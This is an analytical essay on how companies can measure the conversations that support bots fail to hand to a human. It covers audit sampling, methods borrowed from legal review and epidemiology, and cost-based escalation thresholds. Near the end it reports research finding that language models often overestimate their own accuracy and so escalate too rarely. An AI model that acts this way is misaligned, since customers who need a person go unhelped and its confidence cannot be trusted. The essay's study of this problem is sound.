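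A customer who pauses, however, may still intend to reply. Daw, Castellanos and colleagues (2020), in *The Co-Production of Service*, divided a telecommunications company's messaging conversations into five-minute intervals and found no messages in 57.5% of them. Even between the first and last message, 27.6% of the intervals were empty. People go to look for an account number or do something else. A bot that closes the session after fifteen minutes will cut off some customers who meant to reply, and will log them as contained.

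Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, tried to estimate how often this happens, using 70,662 chats between customers and human agents at a US food-delivery company. The data had no customer identifiers, so they couldn't match returning customers directly. Instead, they searched for chats that opened with a remark about being cut off or timed out, then manually searched the previous 60 minutes for the conversation that had closed too soon. They verified 96 such cases. Another 5,145 chats had clearly ended well, for instance with the customer thanking the agent. The remaining 65,421 chats, or 93%, fit neither group.

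The 96 are far from a full count, because matching by hand is slow. To estimate the total, the researchers used positive-unlabeled learning, a family of methods that works from a few known cases and many unlabeled ones. They concluded that the system had closed about 19% of the chats prematurely. That figure is rough, because these methods commonly assume that the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Here the known cases are people who came back within the hour and complained about the cut-off, and people who quietly gave up may have differed from them.

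### The Commonwealth Bank's phone calls

Repeat contacts also complicate claims about deflection. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013), a mathematical study of staffing, distinguishes customers who call again after hanging up in the queue from those who call again after speaking to someone. Ignoring either group can make estimates of call volume badly wrong, and so can ignoring customers who call again after talking to a bot.

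In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank maintained the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

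The staff gave a different account. The Finance Sector Union told members in a notice, *WIN*, that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to disclose call volumes.

In August the bank reversed the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. This statement doesn't mention calls, but the union said management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. Lee also reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

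The claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was small. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact center receives about 50,000 phone calls a day. At that rate, the reduction is less than 1% of total calls, and a modest rise in demand would outweigh it.

The bank and the union could both have been right. Suppose the bank had been taking 350,000 calls a week, and demand rose to 360,000 while the bot deflected 2,000. Staff would still have had 8,000 more calls a week to answer than before. The bank needed to know how many calls its staff would have to take, and it could not work that out from the number deflected. Before it cut jobs, it should have compared the total number of contacts reaching staff with a forecast of demand without the bot.

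None of this shows that the bot caused the rise. Calls may have increased for unrelated reasons, and the reports contain no weekly volumes from before and after the launch. Siddiqui and Perera use the case to illustrate that contact centers see only the outcomes of the decisions they make, not those of the alternatives. Linking the bot's calls to later ones would have helped show whether callers who dealt with the bot rang back more often than comparable callers who hadn't. If they did, the bot would have been responsible for at least part of the increase.

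The bank has since replaced its older systems with a platform built with Microsoft. The bank reports that in May 2026 customers resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions "end to end within the messaging channel", in Tarre's words. That figure could still include interactions in which a customer got an answer and then phoned the next day.

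## The view that contained conversations must be sampled and reviewed

In the running example, 210 customers who need a human never contact the company again. On this view, the company can estimate how many there are only by reading conversations. It should draw a random sample of contained conversations, have qualified people judge which of them needed a human, and scale the result up to all contained conversations.

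The sample has to be random because people who choose which conversations to read usually look for something, such as a complaint or an angry tone, which affects how many failures they find. In a random sample, a quiet conversation that nobody had reason to read is as likely to be included as any other.

### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have a similar problem. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, which may mean searching millions. Lawyers use keywords or software to pick out the documents likely to be relevant and discard the rest. A relevant document that gets discarded resembles a missed escalation, because the other side doesn't know it exists and nobody will find it without searching the discarded documents.

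The standard check is the elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of discarded documents estimates how many relevant documents the search missed. The elusion rate corresponds to the share of contained conversations that should have been escalated. Lawyers also want to know recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, which corresponds to 100% minus the miss rate.

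Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that people often mistake a low elusion rate for high recall, much as they confuse the missed share with the miss rate. In their example, the elusion rate is 5% but recall is only 55%.

Deal Genius ran this test in a patent case between it and O2COOL. It read 2,397 documents from a discard pile of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. In *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, the court's special master, Favro, applied this rate to the pile, which had since grown to 662,502 documents. He estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, compared with the 54 that Deal Genius had just handed over. Because the estimate is based on only two finds, it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 2,000.

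O2COOL then proposed a new search term, which turned up 28 relevant documents. None of them had been in the sample, and Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test. That reason is weak, because the sample contained only 0.4% of the pile and had an 89% chance of missing all 28. Favro was still right to order more searching, since a random sample is useful for estimating how many documents are missing but finds few of them. Similarly, a company that reads 400 contained conversations and finds 32 missed escalations will not learn which other customers it failed.

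### From a sample to a miss rate

Suppose the company in the running example reads a random 400 of its 7,000 contained conversations and finds 32 that needed a human. The missed share in the sample is 8%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the company needs an interval around it. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages. If *p* is the share found, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

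(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 32 out of 400, this gives 5.7% to 11.1%. The company can then work out the miss rate in two steps:

1. Multiply by the 7,000 contained conversations. The number of missed escalations is between about 400 and 775, with a best estimate of 560.
2. Divide by everyone who needed a human. If the 2,000 warranted escalations are taken as known, the miss rate is between 400 ÷ 2,400 and 775 ÷ 2,775, or about 17% to 28%.

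Before anyone read the sampled conversations, the logs and the agents' reports were consistent with any miss rate from zero to 78%. The table shows the results the company would get from smaller and larger samples with the same share of missed escalations.

| Conversations read | Misses found | Missed share | Missed escalations | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 290 to 1,050 | 13% to 34% |
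| 400 | 32 | 5.7% to 11.1% | 400 to 775 | 17% to 28% |
| 1,600 | 128 | 6.8% to 9.4% | 475 to 660 | 19% to 25% |

Four times as much reading makes the interval about half as wide. (The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, so the last row slightly overstates the uncertainty.)

Legal teams often use standard sample sizes without working out what size they need. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points. A sample of 385 gives a margin of five points. Both margins apply to the share of documents in the collection that are relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that people quote these margins as if they applied to recall, the share of relevant documents that the review finds. The margin for recall can be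 several times larger, and in their view such a sample "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

The problem is worst when reviewers are looking for something rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which reviewers read 1,500 of 491,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the interval runs from 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats an estimate of the total number of relevant documents as exact. The support company gets a more useful answer from 400 conversations because 8% of them are misses.

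A company that reports only its best estimate of the miss rate has a reason to read as few contained conversations as possible. If it reads 20, it has a 19% chance of finding no misses and reporting a miss rate of zero. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out this perverse incentive for people who evaluate their own searches. Reporting the interval as well removes most of this incentive, because finding no misses in 20 conversations is still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 14%.

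### Reading the escalated conversations too

The calculation so far takes its count of 2,000 warranted escalations from the human agents' reports. The agents may have used a looser standard than the reviewers do, or may have forgotten to record that some escalations were warranted. To check, the company can have the same reviewers read a sample of the 3,000 escalated conversations.

Webber tested how to divide the reviewing between the two groups. In most of the cases he tried, drawing 20% of the sample from the items a search accepted and 80% from those it rejected gave intervals close to the narrowest possible. For the support company, that means reviewing about 100 escalated conversations alongside the 400 contained ones. If 67 of the 100 needed a human, the estimate of warranted escalations is 2,010, and the interval for the miss rate widens only slightly, to between 16% and 29%.

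Correcting mistakes in the agents' reports has the larger effect. If the reviewers find that only 50 of the 100 escalated conversations needed a human, the number of warranted escalations falls to 1,500. The best estimate of the miss rate rises from 22% to 27%, although the number of missed escalations stays the same.

With two samples, the company can't get the interval from a single Wilson calculation, so Webber recommends simulation. A computer draws many plausible values for the number of relevant items in each group and calculates recall from each pair. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. In tests modeled on legal searches, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for an older method based on the bell curve.

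Courts have disagreed about whether lawyers must sample the accepted documents. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling by a federal court in Washington. Both sides accepted sampling of the discard pile, but the court refused to make the defendants re-read documents they already planned to hand over, reasoning that this could not reveal whether anything was missing. That is correct if the aim is to count misses, but a company that wants its bot's miss rate also needs to know how many escalations were warranted, because they are part of the denominator.

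In a case about insulin prices, by contrast, a judge required an elusion sample from the whole collection, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains. The company Express Scripts had proposed leaving out documents its staff had already checked, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025). Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in this and similar cases, so he has a side in the dispute, but his argument can be checked with arithmetic.

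Forrest imagines a set of five million documents, of which human reviewers have accepted 250,000 and rejected 750,000, while software has set aside the other four million unreviewed. Based on an elusion sample, an estimated 80,000 of those four million are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But recall falls to 37% after samples of the other two groups show that 10% of the accepted documents are irrelevant and 40% of the rejected ones are relevant.

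Almost all of that fall comes from the documents the human reviewers rejected. Correcting the accepted documents alone would lower recall only from 76% to 74%. The more important lesson for support bots is therefore that the sample must be drawn from all conversations that ended without a human. If the company samples only the 6,700 conversations that Intercom's rules count as resolved, it leaves out the 300 that went visibly wrong. If all 300 needed a human, the company can find only the other 260 misses, and its estimated miss rate is about 12% instead of 22%.

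Real searches show similar gaps. ACEDS cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a review tool reported 100% recall, based on a sample of the documents it had discarded. When an expert read a random sample of the entire collection without knowing the reviewers' classifications, recall was 64%. The tool's sample did not include the many relevant documents that human reviewers had rejected.

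### Rare but serious misses

The harm from a missed escalation may range from a few wasted minutes to the loss of a customer's savings. Suppose the company worries most about customers who report that a stranger has taken over their account. It reads 300 contained conversations and finds none in which the bot failed to escalate such a report.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the true share is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, because a share of 1% would leave only a 5% chance of finding nothing in 300 conversations. One percent of 7,000 is 70, so the company can't rule out that the bot has kept dozens of customers whose accounts were under attack from reaching a human agent. If there were 35 such customers, a sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of containing none of them. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding a case.

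It can learn more by reading extra conversations on the topics where serious misses are likely. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The company divides the contained conversations into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the group. Suppose 700 of the 7,000 contained conversations concern risky topics such as fraud and account access:

| Topic | Contained conversations | Read | Misses found | Share | Estimated misses |
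|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 700 | 220 | 66 | 30% | 210 |
| Other | 6,300 | 180 | 10 | 5.6% | 350 |
| Total | 7,000 | 400 | 76 | | 560 |

The misses must be weighted because the sample contains a disproportionate share of risky conversations. Each risky conversation in the sample represents only about three others like it, while each ordinary one represents 35. A manager who skipped the weighting and divided the 76 misses by the 400 conversations read would get 19% and wrongly conclude that the bot had missed 1,330 escalations.

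For the risky topics, the interval now runs from 24% to 36%. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 40 of these conversations, and the interval would have been roughly 18% to 45%. But because the company read fewer ordinary conversations, the interval for all missed escalations is about 15% wider than with a simple random sample. Reading about 75 risky and 325 ordinary conversations would have made the total slightly more precise than simple sampling, but the estimate for fraud would have been less precise than it is now. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample for most legal reviews, and strata only where there is a specific reason to think that groups differ, but account takeovers seem a good enough reason to use strata here.

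### When reviewers read mainly flagged conversations

A company may review only the contained conversations that a complaint or an automatic rule has flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive get a definitive examination and most patients who test negative don't.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsy three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones,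 so they don't find most of the cancers that the scan misses.

The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that the patients with a biopsy are typical of all patients with the same scan result:

- Abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers
- Normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

The scan therefore detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. In real data from *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated share of cancers detected from 97% to 86%.

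The assumption behind the correction is that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to do a biopsy had nothing to do with whether the patient had cancer. Support teams break this assumption when they read only conversations that look bad. Suppose a rule flags 500 of the 7,000 contained conversations because the customer swore or repeated a question. Reviewers read 100 of these and find that 40 needed a human. The company could make two opposite mistakes:

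- If it counts only the 40 misses it has seen, the miss rate is 40 ÷ 2,040, or 2%.
- If it applies Begg and Greenes as though the 100 were typical of all contained conversations, it estimates 2,800 missed escalations and a miss rate of 58%.

The true rate is 22%. To find it, the company has to read some unflagged conversations. Suppose it reads a random 325 of the 6,500 and finds 18 misses. Applying the correction to each group separately, as in stratified sampling, gives 200 misses among the flagged conversations and 360 among the unflagged ones, or 560 in all.

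Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, likewise recommend examining a random share of the people who test negative. Their own data, from a prostate-cancer screening study, show how hard this can be in medicine. Of the participants with three negative tests, 220 had no biopsy and only one did, because a computer program had spotted something on that patient's scan. The correction formula therefore has to estimate the disease rate in the other 220 from a single, atypical patient. Biopsies are invasive, which is a good reason not to do more of them, whereas reading a support transcript does the customer no physical harm.

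*Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a more practical compromise. The researchers planned to follow up all 85 children a screening test had marked as at risk and the first 92 of the 205 marked as low risk. They then used the Begg and Greenes correction to account for the other 113. The correction works if the children who enrolled early were like those who enrolled later. A support company can avoid that assumption by choosing at random which contained conversations to review.

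The correction is unreliable when reviewers find only a few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 57% to 77%. Finding none would raise it to 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical-cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. Reviewers therefore need to read enough unflagged conversations to find more than a handful of misses.

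### Estimating the total from two detection methods

A company that has two ways of finding missed escalations can also estimate how many neither has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose a language model picks out suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers confirm that 200 of them are missed escalations. Separately, staff trace repeat contacts and confirm 150. There are 60 conversations on both lists. The model found 60 of the 150 misses that the repeat contacts revealed, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all misses, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the general formula:

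total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500

The two methods together found 290 different misses, so about 210 remain undetected. Chapman's version of the formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to reduce bias in small samples, gives a total of 497 misses, with a 95% interval of 417 to 576.

That interval accounts for chance but not for a false assumption. The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that a miss found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. It also requires that staff match the two lists correctly and that every miss has the same chance of being found. The running example has 560 missed escalations, and the following breakdown shows how the formula could put the total at 500:

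| Type of miss | All misses | Found by the model | Found by repeat contacts | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 240 | 120 | 90 | 45 |
| Quiet | 320 | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | 560 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Customers with an obvious problem tend to come back and to write angry messages, which the model detects. The same misses therefore appear on both lists more often than they would by chance, and the formula gives too low a total. If the company can tell the two types apart, it can apply the formula to each and get the correct totals, 240 and 320. But it can't do this if it has never noticed the difference between them. And if some customers politely accept a wrong answer and never return, neither method can find them, and no version of the formula will count them.

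Dependence can also push the estimate up. Suppose staff phone every customer whose conversation the model flagged. Some of those customers no longer need to contact the company, so they never appear on the second list. If the overlap falls from 60 to 40 while the other counts stay the same, the estimate rises from 500 to 750, even though the service has improved.

A company with only two methods cannot test whether they are independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* acknowledges this limitation for records of workplace deaths in Norway. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, since a third makes it possible to check the other two, but only one of the studies it reviews used that many.

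A better solution is to make one of the methods a random sample, which epidemiologists call an anchor stream. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) illustrates this with a community where people who feel at risk volunteer for a disease test. The volunteers are not typical, so researchers also test a random sample of residents. They draw the sample after the voluntary testing has ended, so that it can't influence who volunteers. This design makes the two methods independent, so researchers don't have to assume that they are.

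For the support company, the model's 200 confirmed misses correspond to the volunteers who tested positive. The company sets them aside and reads a random 400 of the other 6,800 contained conversations. If it finds 21 misses, the estimate is 200 + 6,800 × 21/400, or 557, with an interval of about 435 to 735, compared with 400 to 775 from the simple audit of 400 conversations. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) finds that combining a small random sample with existing detection in this way is often much more precise than either the sample alone or ordinary capture-recapture.

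### Cost, privacy and missing outcomes

The most common objection to auditing is probably its cost. If a reviewer needs four minutes per transcript, 400 transcripts take about 27 hours. That is a modest expense for a large company, because the necessary sample hardly grows with the number of conversations. A company with 700,000 contained conversations also needs to review only 400 to get an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%. A small company would have to read a much larger share of its transcripts, though it could combine several months. US courts weigh the same tradeoff, and the law firm Hunton describes a ruling that an elusion test was reasonable and proportional in the circumstances.

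The work of reviewing conversations becomes a stronger objection if a company wants to track small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the missed share from 8% to 10%, it would have to read roughly 3,200 contained conversations from before the change and another 3,200 from after. An audit of 400 a month would reveal a collapse in service but not the effect of most adjustments to the bot.

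Language models can do much of the reading. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that in the Redgrave study of 45,004 documents, an AI tool found 88% of the relevant ones, while a team of 24 people using older software found 64%. The AI review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time and the team's took about 1,123, according to eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study* (2026). A support company could have a model read all 7,000 contained conversations. It would still need people to judge a random sample to correct for the model's errors, just as Redgrave needed an expert's reading to learn how much each review had missed.

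Privacy is a harder problem because transcripts can contain addresses, payment problems and medical details, and customers who wrote to a bot may not expect a stranger to read them. Reviewing a random sample, about 6% of the contained conversations in the example, exposes fewer people than reviewing all of them. Removing names and account numbers also helps, but it can remove details the reviewer needs, such as the tracking number that would let them check whether the package was moving.

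Even a complete transcript may not show what happened to the customer, as in the parcel conversation. Defenders of audits can reply that reviewers should see the records a human agent would have had at the time, including the tracking history and the customer's account.

More information can also bias the reviewers. Grossman and Cormack compare document reviewers who know how a colleague classified a document to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. Someone who audits only contained conversations knows that the bot treated them all as safe to keep. The company can hide this by mixing in escalated conversations and cutting those off just before the handover. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a second pass in which reviewers see the original decision, reconsider any disagreements, and log every judgement they change. The company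 could also wait until this pass to tell reviewers what happened to the customer afterwards. Reviewers will still disagree about some cases, and if a customer misunderstood a correct answer and quietly gave up, the company's records may not show it.

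## The view that escalation is a decision about uncertainty and cost

On this view, a company should judge a bot's decision about whether to escalate by what was knowable at the time. A reviewer who reads the finished conversation can see whether the bot was right, but the bot had to decide when it could only estimate how likely it was to be right. It should have escalated if the expected cost of a mistake was greater than the cost of a human's time. A missed escalation is any conversation that met this condition but that the bot kept.

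### Coverage and selective risk

The idea belongs to selective prediction, in which a system gives each case a confidence score, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

For a support bot that escalates whenever it abstains, coverage is roughly the containment rate. The two aren't identical, because a customer who leaves before the bot answers is contained but not covered. If an error means keeping a conversation that needed a human, selective risk is the share of contained conversations that should have been escalated. The bot in the running example has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 8%.

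*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option to abstain to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rule for trading off errors against rejected cases when both have a cost. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener reframed the problem in 2010 as a trade-off between risk and coverage, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

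Suppose the company ranks all 10,000 conversations by the bot's confidence and works out what would happen if the bot kept only the top half, the top 70% and so on:

| Coverage | Contained | Missed escalations | Selective risk | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 150 | 3% | 6% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 560 | 8% | 22% |
| 85% | 8,500 | 1,360 | 16% | 53% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2,560 | 26% | 100% |

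Risk rises with coverage because the bot's confidence scores are lowest on the hard conversations. Raising coverage from 70% to 85% adds 1,500 contained conversations, and 800 of them need a human. But in the first section's example, the bot kept 1,000 more conversations and the missed share fell slightly. That can happen only if the confidence scores rank conversations badly, since the added conversations were easier than those the bot was already keeping.

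A bot's error rate therefore means little without its coverage. The bot in the table makes 8% errors at 70% coverage but 3% at 50%, so it is better than a bot that makes 5% errors at 50% coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same coverage, or by the area under the whole curve, where a smaller area is better.

The choice of confidence score can greatly affect how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for Qwen-7B, a small language model, on science exam questions. One score is the average probability the model gives to the words of its answer, and the other comes from asking the model to check that answer. When errors had to be kept to 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of questions with the first score but 46% with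 the second. The second score helped much less on questions about common misconceptions, so a company has to test a score on its own conversations.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Selective prediction describes the trade-off but doesn't determine where on the curve a bot should operate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive that point from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the bot is right, *c*ₗ the cost of escalating and *c*𝑤 the cost of an error.

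1. Escalating costs *c*ₗ, whether or not the bot would have been right.
2. Keeping the conversation costs nothing if the bot is right and *c*𝑤 if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*𝑤.
3. The bot should escalate if *c*ₗ < (1 − *p*) × *c*𝑤, which rearranges to *p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝑤.

Suppose a handover costs $8 and an error costs $40. The threshold is then 1 − 8/40, or 0.80. If 70% of packages with a tracking history like the parcel customer's arrive on time, telling the customer to wait has an expected cost of 0.30 × $40, or $12. That is more than the $8 handover, so the bot should escalate.

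The customer may bear much of that $40, or the company may bear it only months later, when the customer shops elsewhere. If the company counts only $10 of it, perhaps the cost of handling a second contact, the threshold falls to 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. A bot that follows the rule perfectly will then keep conversations in which it has a 75% chance of being wrong, and fail most of those customers, because the expected cost of an error on the company's books is $7.50, less than the $8 cost of escalating.

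*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) includes lost customers in its costs for a content-moderation system. It puts the cost of a human review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error, which implies a threshold of 0.36. But its cost formula counts each error twice, as a loss if the system lets it through and as a saving if a reviewer catches it, which raises the implied threshold to 0.68. In the paper's tests, the best threshold was consistently near 0.5.

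The threshold also depends on the topic. If wrongly reassuring someone whose account has been stolen costs $2,000, the bot should keep the conversation only if its answer is at least 99.6% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $5, the bot should never escalate, because the handover costs more than the mistake. If a long queue raises the cost of a handover from $8 to $20, the ordinary threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so a conversation that would normally count as a missed escalation may not count as one when the queue is long.

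Companies can replace extreme thresholds with rules. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes that sends certain cases to a manager regardless of the models' confidence. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a model can propose a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, based on a running record of clarifications and requests for a person.

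### Counting missed escalations by expected cost

To measure misses under this standard, a company needs to know how likely the bot was to be right in each contained conversation. It can estimate this by having reviewers judge a random sample, sorting the sample by confidence score and calculating the share the bot got right at each level. Suppose the result for the running example is as follows, and the reviewers' 560 misses are exactly the conversations the bot got wrong:

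| Probability that the bot is right | Contained conversations | Errors | Expected cost of keeping each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5,500 | 110 | $0.80 |
| 90% | 800 | 80 | $4 |
| 60% | 500 | 200 | $16 |
| 15% | 200 | 170 | $34 |
| Total | 7,000 | 560 | |

If a handover costs $8, the bot should have escalated the last two groups, so it missed 700 escalations rather than 560. It answered 330 of those 700 conversations correctly and 370 incorrectly. The other 190 errors occurred in conversations the bot was right to keep, because catching them would have meant escalating thousands of others. Those 190 customers still got a wrong answer, and a reviewer would count them. If 2,800 of the 3,000 escalated conversations were also below the threshold, the miss rate is 700 ÷ 3,500, or 20%.

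The company can also calculate the avoidable cost of each miss by subtracting the $8 handover from the expected cost of not escalating. This comes to $8 for each of the 500 conversations in the third group and $26 for each of the 200 in the fourth, for a total of $9,200. If the company counts only $10 per error, only the 200 in the fourth group still count as misses, at 50 cents each, and the estimated avoidable cost falls to $100 with no change in the bot or its customers.

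A raw confidence score can't replace the probabilities in the table. IBM's chatbot platform treats a message as outside the bot's scope if its score is below 0.2, and Qian and colleagues say that only a small fraction of chatbot designers try to change this default. The score is a classifier's confidence, reduced if the message is unlike its training examples. It isn't a probability of being right, so the default's resemblance to the threshold for a $10 error is accidental. The system recognized 79% of out-of-scope messages on average across all their test data, but 55% on three datasets meant to resemble real business data. On those three, the bot would have tried to answer almost half the messages it wasn't built for.

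*LoMASA* used test cases to choose confidence thresholds intended to keep errors to at most 10% of the decisions a model made by itself. For deciding whether to escalate, the threshold was 0.619 for the first model and 0.997 for the second, which takes over when the first is unsure. A designer who took the second model's scores at face value and set its threshold at 0.90 would have accepted too many errors.

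### How eight language models decided

A company that simply tells a language model to escalate when necessary leaves the threshold to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models from four families used on five datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests canceled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two movies a viewer preferred, and whom a self-driving car should save in a crash.

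The model first predicted the human's decision. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, and treated this as the model's implied threshold. They left out the self-driving car cases, most of which the models escalated.

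The thresholds ranged from about 53% to above 100%. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line has the model escalating more than half of its cases even when the stated accuracy is perfect. Neither model size nor model family predicted the thresholds. GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%. With an $8 handover, GPT-5-mini's threshold would be the right policy for a company whose errors cost $17, and GPT-5-nano's would be right for one whose errors cost $89. A company that switched between them to save money could change its miss rate considerably without changing any settings.

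The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but was 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 too high in another. Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower escalation threshold. If a bot is meant to escalate when its chance of being right is below 0.80, but it overestimates that chance by 15 points, it will escalate only when the true chance is below 0.65. The inference is indirect, though, since a model that rarely escalates for some other reason would also look overconfident.

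DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct two of the models by adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also let the models reason at greater length before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
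| Cost sentence only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The paper's introduction claims that the cost sentence has no effect by itself, but this is true only of Qwen. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on the movie data, which it had not trained on. But the prompt supplied the probability, which removed most of the difficulty. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its success rate at the four-to-one cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%. A support bot isn't normally told how often it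 is right in such cases, but the experiment gives companies a good reason to try estimating this from their audits and adding it to the prompt.

None of the tasks was customer support. Each had two possible answers and a recorded human decision for comparison, whereas a support conversation can go wrong in many ways over several turns. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses 703 customer-support conversations, but it scores whether the bot follows the company's policies, not whether it hands over to a human at the right time.

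The eight models are also no longer the newest, and tests of escalation with later models measure something different. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), another model passes the judgements it is unsure about to GPT-6, so GPT-6's own willingness to escalate is not tested. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent whose final answer is wrong tells the user that it is uncertain. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives something close to a miss rate, but it counts warning a customer as a success even if the agent doesn't find someone to help.

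### Learning to defer

The threshold of 0.80 is based on the assumption that the human is always right. This was true by definition in the experiment, which used the human's decision as the correct answer. Support staff make mistakes too, and they can't solve every problem.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies a junior AI agent that can pass work to a senior one, includes the helper's reliability in the calculation. If *q* is the probability that the helper is right, escalating costs *c*ₗ + (1 − *q*) × *c*𝑤, and the threshold becomes:

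*p* < *q* − *c*ₗ/*c*𝑤

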